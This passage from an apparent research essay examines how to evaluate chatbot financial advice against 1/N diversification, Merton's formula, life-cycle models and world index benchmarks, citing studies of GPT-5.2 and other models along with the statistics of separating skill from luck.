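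They are right that Markowitz never meant investors to extrapolate the last few years mechanically. He wrote in 1952 that the inputs should combine statistics with the judgement of practical people. But requiring only that inputs be "plausible" is a lenient test when the person choosing them already knows roughly how shares and bonds have done. DeMiguel and colleagues had also tried letting the sample grow over time instead of dropping the oldest month, and found that it helped only slightly.

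Another objection is that the formula divides the holdings by their total, which produces enormous weights when the total is close to zero. Suppose an investor estimates excess returns of 1.1% and −1% for two assets like those in the earlier example. The two numbers are then 2.09 and −2.089, which add up to 0.001, so the weights are 209,000% and −208,900%. Without the division, an investor with a risk aversion of 5 would hold about 525% of the first asset and −525% of the second, and keep her own money in the risk-free asset. These positions are still very large, but about 400 times smaller. In the industry data, DeMiguel and colleagues found weights as extreme as −3.8 million per cent.

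Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek suggested in 2012 that DeMiguel and colleagues' results might be due to how they constructed the portfolios, and proposed strategies that improved on the earlier ones. The criticism clearly applies to Markowitz's original method, which can produce extreme long and short positions. It is less damaging to the study as a whole, because models that ban short sales cannot produce such positions, and they did not consistently beat 1/N either. DeMiguel and colleagues also reported similar results for portfolios that included the risk-free asset.

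Allen, Lizieri and Satchell's *In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation: What If We Can Forecast?* (2019) examines how much forecasting skill an investor needs for optimisation to be worthwhile. They measured skill by the correlation between forecast and actual returns. In their simulations, a manager employs one analyst per stock, estimates the inputs from 60 months of data and invests for the next 120 months. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of skill and number of stocks.

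With almost no forecasting skill (a correlation of 0.001 between forecast and actual returns), 1/N had a higher Sharpe ratio than optimisation whether there were 10, 100 or 500 stocks. With a correlation of 0.07, which means forecasting a stock's direction correctly in 53.5% of months, optimisation did at least as well as 1/N for every number of stocks. With 500 stocks, its Sharpe ratio was more than five times as high.

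Skill also reverses the effect of adding assets. In DeMiguel and colleagues' calculation, every new asset adds estimation error. In Allen and colleagues' formula, a new asset helps, other things being equal, if the square of the skill correlation exceeds one divided by the number of months of data. With a correlation of 0.07, that takes about 204 months. The simulations favoured optimisation more than this formula does, and Allen and colleagues concede that the simulations may have favoured it too much, because the manager's model of risk matched the one that generated the returns.

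They then tested the method on 1,500 to 3,000 real stocks a month in each of three regions, from 2000 to 2014, deducting trading costs of 0.5%. Each forecast used one of seven published indicators, such as recent price changes or dividend yields. In Europe, all seven indicators produced significantly higher Sharpe ratios than 1/N, typically three to four times as high. In Asia outside Japan, six produced significantly higher ratios. In the United States, where the forecasts were least accurate, the ratios were about double those of 1/N on average, but few of the differences were statistically significant.

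Michaud, Esch and Michaud (2019), in *Comment*, replied that Allen and colleagues had assumed away most of the estimation error. In their own simulations, equal weights still beat optimisation at a skill correlation of 0.1, and they thought investors might need 0.3 or more. All three work for an investment firm and recommend an optimiser named after Michaud, so they had an interest in showing that ordinary optimisers fail. Their criticism applies more to the formula, which takes the covariances as known, than to the tests on real stocks, where Allen and colleagues had to estimate them.

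Those tests have a different weakness, because they used indicators that were already famous for having worked. The same blog post mentions a 2018 paper in which Hsu and colleagues argued that nearly all claims that optimisation is superior suffer from data snooping, meaning that researchers report the methods that happened to succeed on data they had already seen. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the investor can forecast at all. A fund manager with a research department may have the small amount of skill required, but someone choosing among the funds in a pension plan probably doesn't.

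### Combining the two rules

An investor doesn't have to choose one rule or the other. Tu and Zhou (2011), in *Markowitz meets Talmud*, mixed them, and their reasoning uses the distinction between bias and noise. The weights under 1/N are biased, since they differ from the true best weights, but they have no noise because they never change with the data. Optimised weights have little or no bias but a lot of noise. If a fraction δ of the portfolio follows the optimised weights and the rest follows 1/N, the expected loss is proportional to

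(1 − δ)² π₁ + δ² π₂

where π₁ is the loss from the bias of 1/N and π₂ is the loss from the noise in the optimised weights. The best fraction is δ = π₁ / (π₁ + π₂). If the two losses are equal, the investor should split the money evenly between the rules, which halves the loss. If noise is nine times as costly as bias, only a tenth should follow the optimised weights, and the loss is just 10% lower than with pure 1/N.

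In one of their simulations, with 25 assets and 120 months of data, Tu and Zhou combined 1/N with Markowitz's method and with three later refinements of it. The figures below are average returns, adjusted for risk.

| Optimising method | Alone | Combined with 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| Markowitz | −81.09% | 3.84% |
| Jorion | −7.85% | 5.79% |
| MacKinlay and Pástor | 1.78% | 1.86% |
| Kan and Zhou | 1.61% | 5.09% |

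Pure 1/N earned 3.85%, more than any of the four methods alone, but two of the combinations earned more. The investor also has to estimate δ from data, and the third combination gained so little because that estimate was poor.

*Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* (Yuan and Zhou, 2024) found that such combinations beat 1/N when there are few assets relative to months of data, but not when there are many. With more assets than months, the usual formula can't be computed. For that case, Yuan and Zhou added portfolios built from known market anomalies or by machine learning. This improved on 1/N substantially, but they warn that the anomalies may not last.

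The evidence has moved somewhat towards optimisation since 2009. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the original study with data up to 2023. Again no strategy beat 1/N in every dataset and on every measure. But strategies from the original study had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N in 19 cases, up from five in the original. They attribute the change to more volatile markets.

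The 19 cases come from 72 comparisons tested at the 10% significance level, so chance alone could account for about seven. Twelve of the 19 are in the two datasets of American shares sorted by size and book value, and only one each is in the industry data and the S&P sectors.

Gelmini and Uberti also support part of Kritzman and colleagues' argument about short samples. In the industry data, Markowitz's method had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.06 when it used the previous ten years and 0.39 when it used all the data available at the time, compared with 0.22 for 1/N. But no ordinary investor could have followed it, because it required trading about 34 times the value of the portfolio every month.

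### When equal weights are the best weights

Several researchers have worked out what would have to be true for 1/N to be the best portfolio, which gives an evaluator something to check. *Mean-Variance versus Naïve Diversification*, a 2017 paper by Yan and Zhang, starts from a market in which one common factor, the market as a whole, explains all differences in expected returns. In that market the best portfolio is the market portfolio, and the Sharpe ratio of 1/N falls short of it by a factor of

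1 / √(1 + σ²/(Nσₘ²))

where σ is the average volatility specific to each asset, σₘ is the volatility of the market, and the assets are on average as sensitive to the market as the market itself. If σ is 20% and σₘ is 16%, then 1/N achieves 93% of the best possible Sharpe ratio with 10 assets and 97% with 25. An optimiser has almost nothing left to gain, and any estimation error will put it behind. Yuan and Zhou reach a similar conclusion for a wider class of one-factor markets: as the number of assets grows, 1/N approaches the best portfolio.

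If some assets are mispriced, paying more or less than their market exposure justifies, an optimiser can exploit the mispricing, which 1/N ignores. *Mean-Variance versus Naïve Diversification* shows by simulation that with enough mispricing, optimisation wins even when there are many assets. This may explain why most of optimisation's wins in the replication came from shares sorted by size and book value, since small companies and those with low prices relative to book value have at times earned more than a one-factor model predicts.

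Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, give an exact condition for a narrower goal. Equal weights have the lowest possible variance if, and only if, the column of ones is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix. This means that every row of the matrix adds up to the same number. The assets need not be equally risky, as this example with three assets shows:

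| | Asset A | Asset B | Asset C | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Asset B | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Asset C | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 |

Asset C has the highest variance (6), but it moves less with the others, so each asset contributes equally to the risk of an equally weighted portfolio. Moving money from one asset to another can only raise the variance.

Feng and colleagues tested a method based on this condition in a related problem, weighting 13 forecasts of the return on American shares. For forecasts one month ahead, the best weights were often close to equal. At longer horizons, optimised weights regained the advantage. The algebra also applies to portfolios of funds, but whether a given fund menu comes close to meeting the condition has to be checked separately.

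A low-variance portfolio can still have a low Sharpe ratio if it earns very little. In *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)*, Noguer i Alonso (2026) states that for a portfolio to have the highest Sharpe ratio, each asset's expected excess return must be proportional to its covariance with the portfolio. For 1/N, each asset's expected excess return must therefore be proportional to the total of its row in the covariance matrix.

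Suppose a client is choosing between a share fund with 16% volatility and a bond fund with 5% volatility, and the two are uncorrelated. The row totals of the covariance matrix are 256 and 25, so 50/50 is the best mix only if shares have about ten times the expected excess return of bonds, for example 5% and 0.5%. If the expected excess return on bonds is 1% instead, the best mix has about a third in shares. A client who wants a higher return than this mix offers, and can't borrow to buy more of it, should hold more shares.

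Exact equality is therefore very unlikely, but Noguer i Alonso also proves that small departures from the condition cause very little loss. If an investor's beliefs treat all assets alike, so that swapping their names would change nothing, 1/N is the best choice given those beliefs. This justifies equal division among 25 funds about which the adviser knows nothing, but it hardly justifies equal division between shares and bonds, because everybody knows they differ.

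The Sharpe ratio can also overrate a strategy, because it does not separately account for rare, very large losses. Hwang, Xu and In found in *Naive versus optimal diversification* (2018) that 1/N increases the risk of such losses, and they interpreted its better performance as compensation for that risk. An evaluator who cares mostly about the worst years might therefore rank the two rules differently.

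### A bias or a sound rule

In 2001 Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler reported that some members of American pension plans divide their contributions evenly among the funds on offer. They considered this a naive way to diversify, since it lets whoever chose the plan's funds determine the amount of risk. An even split puts 50% in shares if the plan offers one share fund and one bond fund, and 80% if it offers four share funds and one bond fund. Benartzi and Thaler found that the proportion people held in shares depended strongly on the proportion of share funds in the plan.

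Huberman and Jiang later examined the records of more than half a million participants in over 600 plans and found a milder pattern. People tended to pick a few funds and divide their money evenly among them, but those who used more funds were less likely to divide it evenly.

Gigerenzer considers the same behaviour a sound response to uncertainty. In his view, optimisation is best when risks are known, which they aren't in the stock market. DeMiguel and colleagues' results support him on the difficulty of estimating the inputs, but they don't address Benartzi and Thaler's complaint. The 2009 study took each list of assets as given and tested whether other weights could do better than equal ones within it. Benartzi and Thaler were concerned with what happens when the list changes but the client doesn't. *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* raises the same problem, since N could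 be two or five for a list of two bonds and three stocks. Gigerenzer also acknowledges it, naming the size of N and the choice of stocks among the open questions.

Gigerenzer often says that Markowitz himself used 1/N for his retirement savings. The story is partly true. Markowitz told an interviewer that he would have felt stupid if shares had soared when he didn't own them or crashed when he did, so he "went 50-50". Allen and colleagues quote a fuller account, which the journalist Jason Zweig published in 1998. In it, Markowitz said "I should have computed the historic covariances of the asset classes", then admitted that he had split his contributions equally between bonds and equities.

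He did divide his money equally, but he described this as a lapse from his own method and said he did it to avoid regret, not estimation error. He also applied the rule to two broad asset classes, a number he had chosen beforehand.

### When an AI recommends equal division

Suppose a chatbot advises a client to divide her pension money equally among all the funds in her plan. If the plan offers 25 similar stock funds with ten years of returns, an evaluator has little basis for calling the advice biased, because the optimised weights that would serve as the reference answer are mostly noise. They could look completely different if the evaluator repeated the calculation a year later.

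If the plan offers one share fund and one bond fund, the evaluator needs to estimate only two expected returns, two variances and a covariance, and long records exist for both asset classes. Equal division is easier to criticise here, though the criticism still depends on how much risk the client wants to take.

A simple test is to give the chatbot the same client with a different menu of funds. If the plan adds three more share funds and the recommended proportion in shares rises from 50% to 80%, the menu has determined her risk. Of the three evaluators who disagreed about the 40-year-old client at the start, one gave 50% as the reference answer and another gave 80%, so the same rule could satisfy either of them, depending on the menu.

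The verdict also depends on whether the evaluator treats 1/N as a benchmark to beat or as an ideal. If 1/N is a benchmark, a chatbot that recommends more complicated weights should be able to show that they improve on equal ones after costs, whereas if it is an ideal, any departure from equal weights is an error. DeMiguel and colleagues' study supports using 1/N only as a benchmark.

An evaluator can adopt 1/N as the ideal without meaning to. *One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of investment advice from four language models, scores diversification with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums the squared portfolio weights. Lower scores are better. With 20 products, the lowest possible score is 0.05, which requires putting exactly 5% in each, so 1/N gets the best score for every client.

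The study also measures how similar different clients' portfolios are, so it does not rely on the diversification score alone. An adviser who put 5% in each product for both a client of 25 and a client of 64 would get the best possible score for diversification and the worst for personalisation. The study found that the four models recommended moderately diversified portfolios that varied little from client to client. Letting the models search the web improved diversification for all four but made the advice more alike across clients for three.

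## Economic models and market indexes as reference standards for financial advice

After choosing sensible funds, a client still has to decide how much of her money to keep in shares and how much in something safe. Economists have a standard formula for this, which Robert Merton published in 1969. It is the mean-variance formula with only one risky asset:

share in equities = expected excess return / (risk aversion × variance)

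Risk aversion is γ in the earlier formula. A client with a risk aversion of 2 would give up about 1% of her wealth to avoid a coin toss that would raise or lower it by 10%. With a risk aversion of 5, she would give up about 2.4%.

Suppose shares return 5% a year more than safe assets on average, with a volatility of 18%. The variance is 0.18², or 0.0324, so a client with a risk aversion of 2 should hold 0.05 / (2 × 0.0324), or 77%, in shares. The table shows how an adviser who recommends 60% scores.

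| Client's risk aversion | Merton share | Advice of 60% | Yearly cost on savings of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 17 points too cautious | $95 |
| 3 | 51% | 9 points too bold | $36 |
| 5 | 31% | 29 points too bold | $690 |

The last column shows how much the error reduces the client's certainty-equivalent return. The reduction equals half her risk aversion times the variance times the square of the error, so small departures from the optimum reduce it very little. An evaluator who counts every departure as a mistake would mark the adviser wrong for all three clients, although only the most cautious one loses much.

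The formula also requires a forecast of the return on shares, and errors in that forecast change the recommended allocation. For a client with a risk aversion of 3, the best allocation to shares is 41% if the expected excess return is 4% and 62% if it is 6%. Two economists with these forecasts would therefore disagree about whether 60% is too much.

Age does not appear in the formula because Merton's simplest model assumes that the client lives off her savings and has no wages. Suppose a client with a risk aversion of 5 has $100,000 in savings and safe future earnings worth another $100,000 today. She should have 31% of the whole $200,000, or about $62,000, in shares. Her future earnings resemble a bond that she can't sell, so the $62,000 has to come out of her savings, and the proportion of her savings to hold in shares doubles to 62%. Advice to hold 60%, which looked 29 points too high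 when her earnings were ignored, is only 2 points below that.

As she gets older, she has fewer years of earnings ahead and more in savings, so the recommended percentage in shares falls. This is the main reason economists give for holding fewer shares as people age, but it depends on future earnings being safe. If half of her future earnings rose and fell with the stock market, as they might if she worked at a brokerage, she would already have $50,000 at risk in the market and should hold only about 12% of her savings in shares.

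### Following a chatbot's advice for a lifetime

Merton's formula leaves out unemployment, taxes and the chance of dying early. A life-cycle model includes them and computes the best way to save, spend and invest at each age under stated assumptions. The calculation starts with the last year of life, when there is nothing left to save for, and works backwards one year at a time.

Choukhmane and colleagues built such a model for the United States and used it to score OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In the model, people start work at 22, retire at 65 and die by 90. They can lose or change jobs, but they can't borrow. They pay 2025 taxes and receive Social Security in retirement. Safe assets return 2% a year after inflation, and shares return 6.4 percentage points more on average, with a volatility of 20%.

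To find out what people would ask, the researchers had 1,000 American adults each write three prompts, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. They kept the prompts of 952 people. The descriptions averaged 43 words and each question averaged 27. Only about a third of the descriptions gave an amount in dollars.

They then simulated 1,000 people who ask GPT-5.2 for advice every year and follow it exactly. In one example, the simulated person is 26, earns $68,810 and has $24,380 saved. The computer draws a prompt written by a 25-year-old with a similar income and replaces the writer's figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 recommends keeping an emergency fund of three to six months' expenses and investing 15–25% of gross pay. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converts the reply into $44,378 to spend, $5,400 for safe assets and $12,445 for share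 funds. The computer then draws a year of pay and market returns, and the person asks again at 27 with a new prompt.

The researchers compared the results with the optimum from the life-cycle model, with what the survey respondents did, and with GPT-5.2's replies to a detailed prompt that they wrote themselves.

### Better than current behaviour, different from the optimum

The advice looks good compared with what people actually do. A third of the respondents held no shares, and on average respondents had about 30% of their savings in shares. In the simulation, nearly everybody held shares, and the average was around 65%, declining after the age of about 45. More than 20% of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, whereas almost all the simulated people had passed that amount by 30.

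Most of this improvement comes from following the advice perfectly for decades. When the researchers applied the advice only once, to each respondent's current finances, the proportion who owned shares rose by 5 to 10 percentage points and the average holding by about 5 points. They note that their results measure the effect of following the advice, which may differ greatly from the effect of receiving it.

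Compared with the optimum, the advice has several systematic faults. When a job loss cut income by about half, GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by a similar percentage, even for people with plenty of savings. In the life-cycle model, people draw on savings and hardly cut spending. In retirement, more than 98% of recommended withdrawals were 4% of savings or less, in line with a popular rule of thumb, but the optimum was almost always higher. GPT-5.2 also rarely told people to rebalance. If a rise in the market increased someone's proportion of shares by five percentage points, the next year's advice generally kept the higher proportion.

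To score the advice against an optimum, Choukhmane and colleagues needed to know how much risk people should tolerate, and changing that number changed the verdict in the table above. They avoided choosing it by working backwards from the advice. Under the table's assumptions, for example, 60% in shares is the best choice for someone with a risk aversion of about 2.6 and no future earnings. They looked for the levels of risk aversion and patience that would bring the life-cycle model closest to GPT-5.2's advice.

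The best-fitting risk aversion was 5.3, which is within the usual range. The estimated discount factor, which measures patience as the value today of a dollar's worth of satisfaction next year, was 1.034. Economists normally expect it to be slightly below one, and a value above one means caring more about next year than about this one. The researchers consider this unrealistic as a preference, but suggest that high saving targets might make sense if people usually fall short of them.

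Reversing the calculation is fair when nobody knows the client's preferences, because the evaluator objects only to advice that no reasonable preferences would justify. But the result still depends on the model. Even the best-fitting version could not reproduce GPT-5.2's advice that people between 25 and 45 start with few shares and gradually buy more. Standard life-cycle models recommend a high proportion of shares early in life, since most of a young person's wealth is future earnings. Economists have proposed changes to the models that would lower this proportion, such as adding a cost of entering the stock market or letting wages move with share prices. The mismatch could therefore come from a fault in the advice or in the model.

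### What a better prompt changes

The researchers' own "academic prompt" gives GPT-5.2 full details of the client's finances and asks it to act as a trained adviser. This prompt led to steadier spending and a discount factor of 0.99. Withdrawals of 4% or less fell from 98.1% of cases to 8.8%, according to the March 2026 version of the paper by Choukhmane and colleagues, but rebalancing did not improve.

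Missing financial details explain little of this. When the researchers added them to the ordinary prompts and asked for numbers directly, 92.4% of withdrawals were still 4% or less. The academic prompt also mentions life-cycle planning and describes a client who is single, has no dependents and does not care about wealth after death. Dying with a lot of money is a waste for that client, but someone who has said nothing about heirs might reasonably get more cautious advice. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from describing a different client.

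The academic prompt is also an unusual reference standard because the reference answers come from the same chatbot. Comparing answers to the two prompts can show how much the question matters, but it can't reveal mistakes that GPT-5.2 makes under both. Finding one such mistake, the failure to rebalance, required the life-cycle model.

The advice was also noisy. Across five submissions of the same prompt, the recommended proportion of shares had a median standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. The variation was only about a quarter as large when GPT-5 Mini converted a single reply five times, so most of the noise came from the advice itself.

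### Verdicts that follow from the assumptions

The life-cycle model always recommends holding no individual stocks. The researchers gave a single stock an average return of 14.7% and a standard deviation of 82%, based on historical data, and assumed that it earns its high return only because it magnifies the movements of the market. Under that assumption, an investor can get the same return with less risk by holding more of an index fund. The rest of the stock's risk adds nothing to its average return, so the model's assumptions make any holding a mistake. The model treats crypto, gold and collectibles the same way.

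The simulation can't provide evidence against picking stocks, because the researchers assumed the answer. The assumption is still reasonable for most clients. By the same reasoning as in Merton's formula, a client with a risk aversion of 5 should put 2% of her savings in one such stock only if she expects it to earn at least five percentage points a year more than its exposure to the market justifies. Few people have grounds for expecting that. GPT-5.2 seldom recommended much more than 2% anyway. Simulated people who held individual stocks or other risky assets had an average of 2–3% of their wealth in them.

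Debt is a more serious omission. It was among the most prominent words in the prompts, but people in the life-cycle model never owe anything, and the instructions for converting the advice into amounts count debt payments as spending. If a client has a credit card balance at 25% interest, telling her to pay it off before buying shares is probably the best advice she could get, but the simulation would treat the payment the same way as money spent on a holiday.

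### Men's questions and women's questions

The researchers also ran the simulation separately with prompts from different groups. With prompts from women, people had about $60,000 (4.1%) less wealth at 60 than with prompts from men, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended holding 2.9 percentage points less in shares. The gap was about the same size for prompts from people who had missed at least one of five financial literacy questions, again because of lower holdings of shares. For prompts from people who had not recently used AI for financial advice, the gap was about $100,000, mostly because GPT-5.2 advised them to save less.

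More wealth at 60 isn't necessarily better, though. By the life-cycle standard, GPT-5.2 already recommends too much saving, so the people who were told to save less may have received better advice.

Choukhmane and colleagues tested how much of the gender gap came from the questions by randomly adding "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the 83% of prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender. The year's recommended change in diversified shares was 0.96 percentage points lower when a woman had written the prompt, whatever the label, and 0.54 points lower when the label was female and the rest of the prompt was the same. About two-thirds of the 1.5-point gap therefore came from what people asked, and a third from how the chatbot responded to their stated gender. Labels for race had no detectable effect on the recommended portfolio.

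Vereckey applies the split to the gap in lifetime wealth, but the experiment measured only single years of investment advice. It also could not show which advice was better. The life-cycle model does not include sex, so its optimum is the same for men and women, and any difference in advice due to the label counts as an error. A model that included sex might justify some difference, but not necessarily one of 0.54 points or in the same direction.

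### A world index fund as the reference

An evaluator can compare advice with a market index instead of solving an economic model. In *Biased echoes* (2025), Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann compared advice with a Vanguard fund that holds global shares in proportion to their market value. They asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot how to invest $10,000 for clients aged 15, 30 or 50 who wanted to take little, some or a lot of risk. They repeated each of the 27 combinations of chatbot, age and risk level ten times.

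| | Chatbots' portfolios | World index fund |
|---|---|---|
| US companies, as a proportion of shares | Over 93% | 59% |
| Three most heavily traded stocks of the previous three months | Up to 28% | 9% |
| Actively managed funds and individual stocks | Over 51% | 0% |

The chatbots also recommended portfolios with higher fees and a larger share in technology companies. Adding "I don't want to pay any management fees" to the prompt made little difference. A broader request to avoid common investment mistakes, such as poor diversification, worked better, but American investments still made up about 80% of the portfolios.

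The argument for a world index is that it represents the combined holdings of all investors. Someone who puts 93% in American shares is betting that the average investor has undervalued them, and a chatbot is unlikely to know whether that is true. The index is also cheap and easy to buy. However, its weights change even when the client's circumstances don't. If American shares rose by 20% while the rest stayed the same, their weight would rise from 59% to 63%, and an adviser who continued to recommend 59% would become slightly biased against them.

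A share index also cannot show how much a client should have in bonds. For clients who wanted little risk, Copilot put over 46% of the money in the government activities category, which consisted of bond funds. Winder and colleagues counted this as concentration in one sector, but it might be good advice for a cautious client. By Merton's formula, even this allocation could leave the client with too many shares.

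If a chatbot recommends a single fund of American shares, its advice meets one study's standard and fails the other's. Under the life-cycle model, a fund of the whole American market is fully diversified, but its American share is 41 percentage points higher than the world index's. The studies also disagree about managed funds. Choukhmane and colleagues classed mutual funds as diversified, while Winder and colleagues counted actively managed funds as a risk. Their conclusions, that AI advice is mostly well diversified and that it increases portfolio risk, are therefore less contradictory than they sound.

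### Old chatbots and newer ones

*Biased echoes* mainly uses replies collected around the middle of 2023 from GPT-3.5 and early versions of Gemini and Copilot, which are now very old. The researchers later repeated the test with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found the same risks, with even more money in the dominant sectors. Those models are also several generations behind.

In *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (2026), Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan tested newer chatbots, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. From August 2025 they collected recommendations daily and tracked the returns, so the chatbots could not have seen the results beforehand. According to a summary of the paper, the portfolios had 41% in semiconductor companies on average. ChatGPT 5.0 chose about twenty stocks and put 18–20% of the money in Nvidia, while Gemini's median portfolio held four or five stocks.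 ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026) quotes the paper's finding that ChatGPT's portfolio became more concentrated as it traded.

This looks much worse than the advice in the simulated lives, but the question was different. The respondents who wrote prompts for Choukhmane and colleagues asked what to do with their savings. Carlin and colleagues asked for stocks that would beat a market index within a year, or for active management of a portfolio. Nobody can beat an index by holding all of it, so their request ruled out the diversified answer. A good adviser might have questioned the goal of beating the market, and an evaluator could fairly criticise a chatbot for not doing so, but that is a different criticism from saying that it chose the wrong stocks.

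How good the returns look also depends on the market reference. Over six months, the portfolios beat the S&P 500 by a statistically significant 1.75 percentage points. But they were also riskier, with an average beta of 1.6, meaning that they tended to move 1.6 times as much as the market and would be expected to beat it when shares rise. Carlin and colleagues therefore compared each stock with companies of similar size, valuation and recent performance. The advantage fell to 0.64 percentage points and was no longer significant, so by this standard the chatbots showed no clear skill.

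*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) reports that chatbots' answers to simple questions, such as which stocks to buy, did not beat a passive benchmark, but prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning led to an average excess return of 3.04% a month across four chatbots. That would compound to more than 40% a year, which is far too high to be likely to last. Someone choosing a pension portfolio should give more weight to the result for simple questions, since those are closer to what people ask.

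Newer chatbots do not necessarily tailor their advice more closely to the client. *One Size Fits None* found that GPT-4o produced the most client-specific portfolios, while those from the later GPT-5.4 family were more alike.

### Should everyone hold only shares?

Most economists who build life-cycle models agree that people should hold fewer shares as they age. Choukhmane and colleagues relied on this agreement when they judged GPT-5.2 against broad principles that hold across standard models, and they found that it mostly followed them. But Aizhan Anarkulova, Scott Cederburg and Michael O'Doherty argue in *Beyond the Status Quo* (2023) that an even split between domestic and international shares, held for life with no bonds, is better than the usual mixture of shares and bonds that becomes safer with age.

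Their argument depends on how they simulate returns. Merton's formula and the model by Choukhmane and colleagues treat each year's return as independent of the last. Anarkulova and her coauthors instead used the history of nearly 40 developed countries since 1890 and joined stretches of it averaging ten years, which preserves runs of bad years. Inflation is the main danger for bonds. Five years of 10% inflation reduce the purchasing power of a fixed payment by 38%, and a bondholder has no reason to expect to recover the loss. Domestic shares often suffer in the same periods, so bonds protect a long-term investor less than their yearly movements suggest, and less than foreign shares do.

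The same three economists had earlier estimated that an investor in domestic shares had about a 12% chance of losing money after inflation over 30 years. They claim only that bonds have been worse than shares for someone who needs the money to last, not that shares are safe in the long run.

Cliff Asness, of the investment firm AQR, has argued against the general case for holding only shares since the 1990s, and did so again in 2024. He argues that investors should first find the mixture with the highest Sharpe ratio and then borrow if they want more return. If shares have an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 18%, bonds have 1.5% and 6%, and the two are uncorrelated, the best mixture is about 27% shares and 73% bonds. By borrowing $1.75 for every dollar of her own to invest in this mixture, an investor could earn an excess return of 6.7% at the same 18% volatility as shares, which return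 only 5%.

The arithmetic is correct, but most people can't borrow on those terms, and ordinary pension plans don't let them. It also assumes that shares and bonds are uncorrelated, which Anarkulova and her coauthors dispute over long periods. Asness's point is strongest as an explanation of their result, since a client who can't borrow may hold only shares because she has no other way to increase her expected return.

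Two other objections matter more for ordinary clients. First, the historical record contains wars and great inflations, and it is unclear how likely an American retiring today is to live through something similar. A long history also can't include inflation-linked government bonds, which the US Treasury first sold in 1997 and which protect against the inflation that makes ordinary bonds look so bad. Second, people may not keep to the plan. A retired client who sells everything after the market halves would have been better off with a portfolio she could bear to hold, even if it had a lower expected return.

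The evidence for holding more foreign shares is stronger than the evidence for abandoning bonds in old age. Still, the choice of standard greatly affects the score. If a chatbot recommends 45% in shares to a 70-year-old client, its advice might match a standard life-cycle model exactly but would be 55 percentage points too cautious by the all-share standard. GPT-5.2 recommended smaller share allocations for older clients, which counted in its favour but would be a bias by the all-share standard.

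### Popular advice against economic theory

*Popular Personal Financial Advice versus the Professors* (James Choi, 2022) compares the advice in 50 popular personal finance books with economic models. The two often disagree. For example, many of the books recommend saving a steady percentage of income throughout working life, but in a standard model, young people who expect their pay to rise should save little and catch up in middle age, because saving more would cut their spending when they are poorest.

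Choi attributed some of the popular advice to fallacies. The books often justify holding more shares when young by claiming that shares become safe if held long enough, which the 12% estimate contradicts. The recommendation might still be right because of future earnings. An evaluator who scores only the recommended percentage would miss the bad reason, which could mislead a young client whose job depends on the stock market.

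But Choi also found that popular authors account for things the models leave out, such as limited willpower and the need for rules that people can work out for themselves. One common rule is to pay off the smallest debt first. Suppose a client owes $1,000 at 10% interest and $5,000 at 25%, and has $1,000 to spare. Paying off the small debt saves her $100 a year in interest, whereas putting the money towards the large one saves $250. In a standard model, the rule is a mistake that costs her $150 a year. But the rule could be worth more than that if paying off one debt encourages her to keep paying the other.

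Chatbots have probably learned from a great deal of popular advice. *One Advisor for the Whole World*, a working paper from the SAFE research institute in Frankfurt, tested leading models in 21 countries and found that they follow retail financial advice more than academic finance. The models also ignored the household's balance sheet, even when the prompt stated it. Giving nearly the same advice in every country may be defensible if the local differences are small. Ignoring a stated balance sheet is harder to defend, because in the earlier example future earnings alone raised the best holding of shares from 31% to 62%.

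GPT-5.2's preference for round numbers and small withdrawals also resembles the advice in the popular books. In the life-cycle model, these are departures from the optimum because the simulated people follow even complicated instructions perfectly, which real clients don't. To judge whether a simple rule is a bias or a sensible concession to how people behave, an evaluator would need to know how many people follow it, how many would follow the optimal plan, and how much each group loses by falling short.

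## Judging advice by its results

A client who rejects an economist's assumptions may still accept that one portfolio made more money than another. Judging advice by its results applies the correspondence standard, which is agreement with the facts. The evaluator doesn't have to decide which experts to trust. Results also measure what the client wants, which is a good pension rather than agreement with an economist's model. They can also show that a whole profession is wrong, which a panel of its members probably can't.

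Luck can hide the difference between good and bad advice for decades. Knowing the result also distorts people's judgement of the decision, and somebody still has to choose which results count.

### How long it takes to rule out luck

Suppose two advisers recommend different portfolios of shares, with true annual Sharpe ratios of 0.4 and 0.5. If both portfolios have a volatility of 15%, the second would return 1.5 percentage points more a year, which would make a lump sum about 50% larger after 30 years.

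To find out which portfolio is better, an evaluator compares the Sharpe ratios they achieved. O'Connor (2024), in *Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio*, gives a formula for how far luck typically moves the difference between them. Leaving out a small term, the standard error after T years is

√(2(1 − ρ)/T)

where ρ is the correlation between the portfolios' returns. If ρ is 0.9, the standard error is √(0.2/T). Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they rule out luck. Setting 0.1 equal to 2√(0.2/T) gives T = 4 × 0.2/0.01, or 80 years.

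Even after 80 years, the evaluator has only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference, because random variation will make the measured gap smaller than the true one about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take almost 160 years in total.

| Correlation between the portfolios | Years to detect a true difference of 0.1 | Years to detect a true difference of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8 | 2 |
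| 0.9 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 100 |
| 0 | 800 | 200 |

Portfolios that rise and fall together share most of their luck, and the shared luck cancels out when they are compared. But very similar portfolios are unlikely to have very different Sharpe ratios. Using daily returns doesn't shorten the wait, because the benefit of more observations is offset by a smaller difference relative to the noise in each one.

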